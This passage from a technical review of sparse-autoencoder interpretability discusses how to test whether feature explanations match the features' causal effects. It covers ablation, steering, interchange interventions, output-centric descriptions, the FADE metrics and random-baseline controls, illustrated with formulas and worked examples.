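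Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. All three baselines use a trained language model, so testing a claim about what the model learned also requires a random model as a control.

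## Checking explanations against the feature's causal effect

An explanation can predict exactly when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Two of its features, A and B, are active on the word "France" and nowhere else, both with an activation of 4. Later layers use B and ignore A, so the logit of "Paris" (the number that the model turns into a probability) is

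$$z = 0\cdot a + 2\cdot b = 8.$$

The explanation "the word *France*" predicts the activations of both features perfectly. Setting A to zero leaves the logit at 8, so the model still answers "Paris". Setting B to zero lowers the logit to 0, and the answer will probably change. Simulation, detection, fuzzing and embedding scores depend only on the explanation, the texts and the activations. These are the same for A and B, so both features get the same scores despite their different effects on the logit.

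Measuring a feature's causal effect requires an intervention that changes the feature while the model runs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) defines the two usual kinds, ablation and steering. Both first encode the model's activations with the SAE. Ablation then sets the feature to zero, while steering adds a chosen amount to it. The decoder turns the edited features back into activations, and the model continues running with those. Because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, encoding and decoding alone can change the output, so the edited run should be compared with a run that passes through the SAE without any edit.

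### Swapping activations between prompts

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons both ways, a few months after OpenAI released them. Huang and colleagues picked 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

The first test was observational. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit (precision), and 50% of the activating strings fit (recall). One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron was inactive on one instance of "Thursday" and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

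These results are poor for explanations that scored among the best on OpenAI's test. Huang and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five strongly activating passages and five random ones. If a share $p$ of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one random passage reveals the mistake is $1-(1-p)^5$. If $p$ is 0.1%, this chance is about 0.5%.

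The second test treats the explanation as a claim about cause. It uses an interchange intervention, which gives a neuron the activation it had on a different prompt:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
2. Run the model on a source prompt with the year 2000, and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on a base prompt with the year 2023, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
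4. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in this task.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as predicted. With $b$ for the base prompt, $s$ for the source prompt and $M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ for the model's answer after the swap,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(b,s)\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)=M(s)\big].$$

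Single neurons rarely carry a whole concept, so Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons with similar explanations. They used tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 80,000 explanations. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by explanation score and swapped a growing percentage of them. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping random neurons, and only the explanations about numbers did better.

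Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test prompts did much better than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Part of that lead is expected, because the method chose neurons using the same prompts it was tested on. But the result still shows that activations contained useful information about which neurons mattered, and that the explanations had lost most of it.

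The results don't transfer directly to SAE features. GPT-2 XL spreads concepts over hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron had the predicted effect. OpenAI's explainer had also seen only activations, so its explanations didn't describe effects, and the test shows that it is a mistake to read them as if they did.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues instead have the explainer describe the feature's effect. They give it ten prompts and the tokens that become more likely when the feature is amplified, and it summarises what the feature promotes, for example "numbers". To score the explanation, they take 30 other prompts and cut each off at the first token that activates the feature. The model then writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.

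The scorer reads each continuation and computes how likely the explanation is to complete the sentence "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". If $t$ is the explanation, $x$ a prompt, $i$ a continuation with the intervention and $g$ one without it, the intervention score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(t\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(t\mid g)\big]\Big].$$

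Suppose the explanation "fruits and vegetables" has a probability of 0.001 after the normal continuation and 0.02 after the amplified one. The prompt then contributes $\ln(0.02/0.001)$, or about 3.0. A feature with no effect on the text would average 0.

A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to explain, because the model ends up repeating the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same intervention strength, which they measure by KL divergence. This measures how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values:

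$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{w}p(w\mid x)\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p_I(w\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $p$ is the normal probability of each token $w$, and $p_I$ is its probability under the intervention. If two tokens normally have a probability of 0.5 each, shifting them to 0.9 and 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.51, and shifting them to 0.99 and 0.01 gives 1.61. For each feature, a search adjusts the amplification until the divergence is within about 10% of the target.

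Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that features need different amounts of steering for the same effect on behaviour, so adding the same amount to every feature wouldn't be a fair alternative. The amount a feature needs is partly predictable from how closely other decoder directions crowd around its own, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value.

Intervention scores pass two controls. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, a trained SAE's features scored higher than those of a randomly initialised SAE, especially under stronger interventions. Real explanations also scored higher than shuffled ones. Average scores rise in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. Even there, however, the random SAE's features have no explainable effects.

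The feature that promotes words about reputation comes from this layer. Its detection score was only 0.6, but its effect is easy to describe. The feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, and many kinds of text can precede such a word. To describe those texts, an explainer would have to work out how the model predicts the next word, but to describe the effect, it only has to notice a pattern in the output.

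In layer 32, intervention scores have a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. There is little correlation in layer 41 or in early layers, perhaps because nearly all intervention scores in the early layers are low. Fuzzing scores are for explanations written from activating texts, while intervention scores are for explanations written from changes in the output. The negative correlation therefore suggests that features whose inputs are hard to describe sometimes have effects that are easy to describe. It doesn't show that an explanation with a high fuzzing score predicts effects badly, because nobody tested the same explanation both ways.

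### Describing inputs and outputs together

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests the same explanations against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. One feature in the paper is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither observation is enough to describe the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

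They compared the usual explanations, written from activating texts, with two kinds written from outputs. The first, VocabProj, estimates the feature's effect without running the model on any text. It treats the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}$ as if it were the model's final activation vector and converts it into one number per token:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}).$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. The explainer sees the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. The second method, TokenChange, is the only one that intervenes on the model. It amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and shows the explainer the tokens whose logits change most.

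The researchers then tested each explanation in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random features at matched KL divergence. A judge saw the three resulting sets of texts and picked the set that fit the explanation, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

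Across four language models, explanations from activating texts did better on the input test and explanations from outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of explanation improved results on both tests. For Gemma 2, the best combinations gained 6% to 10% over the best single method on each test. The best results on the output test were higher for residual stream features (around 66%) than for MLP layer features (45% to 50%).

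Explanations based on a feature's outputs can sometimes replace those based on its inputs, with less computation. For Gemma 2's residual-stream features, an explanation built from both output methods scored within 3.5 points of the usual explanations on the input test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output descriptions to find inputs for features that had seemed inactive. They generated prompts from the tokens these features promote, which activated 62% of such features in the residual stream but only 9% in MLP layers.

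The output test has the same weakness as detection with random texts. A vague explanation can pass, because the judge only has to rule out two unrelated features. For example, if the feature promotes "bidding war", the explanation "conflict" would probably be enough to pass. The test would be stricter if the two other features had effects similar to those of the feature being explained.

In a manual comparison of 100 Gemma 2 features, the descriptions of inputs and outputs were similar for 41%. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13% had no clear relation between the two. All 100 features had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

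The distinction matters when choosing features for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an input score and an output score. Both start from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, as in VocabProj. The input score is high if the feature is active on those tokens, and the output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model produce them. Features with high output scores steer the model much better, while features with high input scores are relatively ineffective, even when they seem relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering.

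### Four measures of one explanation

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures of how well an explanation fits a feature. Three are based on the feature's activations and one on its effects. A language model does the writing and rating these measures require.

- **Clarity:** it writes texts from the explanation. Clarity is high if these activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do.
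- **Responsiveness:** it rates whether each of about 500 ordinary texts expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. After removing the partial cases, responsiveness is high if the texts that express the concept activate the feature more strongly than the others.
- **Purity:** this uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations are reserved for the concept. It is the average precision, which falls when unrelated texts rank near the top.
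- **Faithfulness:** this measures how much more often the concept appears in the model's output when the feature is changed.

Clarity and responsiveness are each calculated as $|2\times\mathrm{AUROC}-1|$, so chance gives 0 instead of 0.5. AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 both become 0.8 because of the absolute value, so a neuron whose activation is reliably low on the concept also scores high.

For faithfulness, the model continues 50 ordinary texts with the feature set to zero, and again with it multiplied by factors between −50 and 50. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept at zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor,

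$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}.$$

If the concept appears in 4% of continuations at factor zero and in 28% at the best factor, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or 0.25. Taking the best of several factors lets chance variation inflate the score. With 50 texts, faithfulness would average about 0.04 even if the true rate were 4% at every factor.

The table compares three sets of explanations for the same kind of feature, from an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B.

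| Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Written by Puri and colleagues from activating texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| The ten tokens that the feature promotes most | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Better explanations of the inputs raised the first three measures but didn't change faithfulness. A bare list of promoted tokens had the lowest clarity and the highest faithfulness. This agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results.

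Puri and colleagues use distributions and examples to show that the measures can disagree, but they don't report how often this happens. One explanation of a Llama 3.1 8B neuron describes names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". Its simulation score was 0.77, but its purity was close to zero because the neuron also responds strongly to the word "is" and to some kinds of code. Selecting the 10% of explanations with the highest simulation scores raised clarity and responsiveness only slightly and lowered purity.

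An explanation can also score low on clarity but high on responsiveness and purity, as "belt" did for a feature that responds to having something "under one's belt". Clarity was low because texts written about belts didn't activate the feature, but the explanation was close enough to be used to identify the texts that did.

*FADE* is less useful for finding features like the one for reputation. To save computation, it tests faithfulness only if clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5. A feature that people can describe only by its output would probably fail that condition, so *FADE* would skip the test that suits it.

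Faithfulness averaged about 0.01 for neurons and about 0.17 for SAE features, but the interventions differed. Puri and colleagues multiplied a neuron's current activation, which may be close to zero, but used the highest recorded activation for an SAE feature. Without matching the interventions' KL divergence, we can't tell how much of the difference in faithfulness comes from stronger interventions on the SAE features.

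### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

If explanation scores predicted features' causal effects, SAEs with higher scores should be better for steering. Wang and colleagues used SAEBench's detection test to score their 90 SAEs, which combine three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They found that SAEs with higher scores were better for steering, but only slightly.

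For the steering score, a judge rates the model's output from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it expresses the concept ($C$), whether it follows the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{steering score}=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. The averages were only 0.13 to 0.17 across the three language models, so steering with a typical feature mostly failed.

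The rank correlation between the two scores was weak (0.298, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.42) and depended strongly on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520. Each group contained only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be due to chance. The decline still suggests that a result for very sparse SAEs may not hold for denser ones.

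Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They measure confidence as

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ are the $k$ highest token probabilities, and favour features that change $C_k$ the most in either direction. The average steering score roughly doubled, to between 0.29 and 0.40. Selecting by the output score of Arad and colleagues raised it to between 0.23 and 0.29.

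After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted how much an SAE had gained (correlation −0.069, interval −0.20 to 0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the features that steer best.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the gain is a percentage of each SAE's own starting score. Suppose one SAE's steering score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first gains 200% and the second 100%, although the second steers better both before and after. If the second is also more interpretable, then the more interpretable SAE steers better but has the smaller gain. Correlating interpretability with the final steering scores would answer the question more directly.

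The study also compares averages over dictionaries, and a weak relation between averages doesn't show how well a feature's explanation score predicts that feature's own effect. The relation within a single dictionary could be stronger or weaker.

### Causal tests need controls too

Causal tests, like explanation scores, can be too easy. Korznikov and colleagues ran their partly random SAEs through RAVEL, which tests whether features allow precise edits to what a model treats as fact. For example, to make the model place Paris in Japan, RAVEL copies the values of some features, selected with a trained mask, from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should change the country but leave other facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

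In the headline comparison, a random baseline scored 0.73 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. That baseline's decoder directions can move part of the way from their random starting values, so it had learned a good deal. The SAE with a fixed random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the one with a fixed random encoder scored 0.63.

Even those scores are less impressive than they look, because an edit that does nothing would score 0.5. It never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others, so the formula gives (0 + 1)/2. The trained SAEs score 0.22 above that baseline, and the fully fixed decoder scores 0.07 to 0.12 above it. RAVEL therefore distinguishes trained directions from completely random ones but not from partly random ones, perhaps because the mask can select a useful combination from more than 70,000 features. RAVEL also doesn't use written explanations, so a high score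 is evidence for the dictionary but not for its labels.

Steering experiments need random features as a control. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered selected features at three strengths while a model answered multiple-choice questions. The effect on the answer grew with each increase in strength in 51.8% of cases for the selected features and 46.6% for random active features. Because these rates are close, an effect that grows with steering strength is weak evidence of a causal role.

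A successful intervention can also mislead about how the model normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an intervention may bypass the model's natural computation. In the earlier example, feature A is active on "France" but has no effect on the answer. Suppose a later layer responds to A only when A's activation exceeds 10, and A's activation never exceeds 4 in ordinary text. Raising it to 20 would make the model say "Paris". The explanation would then fit both the texts that activate A and the effect of steering it, even though A plays no part in the normal answer.

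Steering often creates unusual activations. In the tests in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the directions in which activations varied on natural prompts. Ablating A on ordinary text would show that it isn't needed. But ablation can also make a feature look unneeded when it is part of the mechanism. If two features each provide enough information for the answer, removing either one alone changes nothing.

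### Monitoring, steering and mechanism

For monitoring, an explanation based on activations can be enough. Someone who uses a feature to flag texts about competitive business needs to know that the feature is active on those texts and rarely on others. It doesn't matter that amplifying the feature makes the model write about war, and it wouldn't matter if the feature had no effect on the output. The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues supports using explanations generated from activating texts for this purpose. These explanations still need good precision and recall on the monitored kind of text, and Huang and colleagues found that even explanations with very high simulation scores can lack both.

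Steering requires evidence about the feature's effect on outputs. Amplifying the same feature would not produce more business writing, however accurately the explanation describes its inputs. The relevant test is what the model writes when the feature is amplified to the intended strength. Whether the feature normally produces that effect is less important.

Claims about mechanism need the most evidence, because the feature has to affect the model's output during ordinary use. Testing this requires ablations or interchange interventions on natural prompts, with random features as a control. The effects should also be specific to the intended output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) checks this in a small artificial model by comparing the change in the intended output with the average change in all the others. Even then, the result may hold only for similar prompts. *Rigorous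 Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that causal interpretations based on steering often fail when the kind of text changes.

A limited search found no 2026 study that directly tests the embedding or detection scores of individual language-model features against their causal effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* is close, but it compares interventions with activation statistics, not with scores of written explanations. In a related experiment by Filus and Pokuciński, deleting features reduced accuracy more for image dictionaries with higher embedding-based scores, but they measured the accuracy of an added classifier instead of the model's own output.

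Embeddings could allow a direct test that takes fairly little compute. Researchers could embed an explanation, embed the model's continuations with and without the feature amplified, and use an AUROC to measure whether the amplified ones are closer to the explanation. They could then correlate this AUROC with the explanation's ordinary embedding score across features. About 85 features would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, if both scores were fairly reliable. The test would need a fixed KL divergence, shuffled explanations and features with similar effects as controls. Because embeddings handle single words poorly, a feature that makes the model write "plus" more often might seem to have no effect that matches its explanation.
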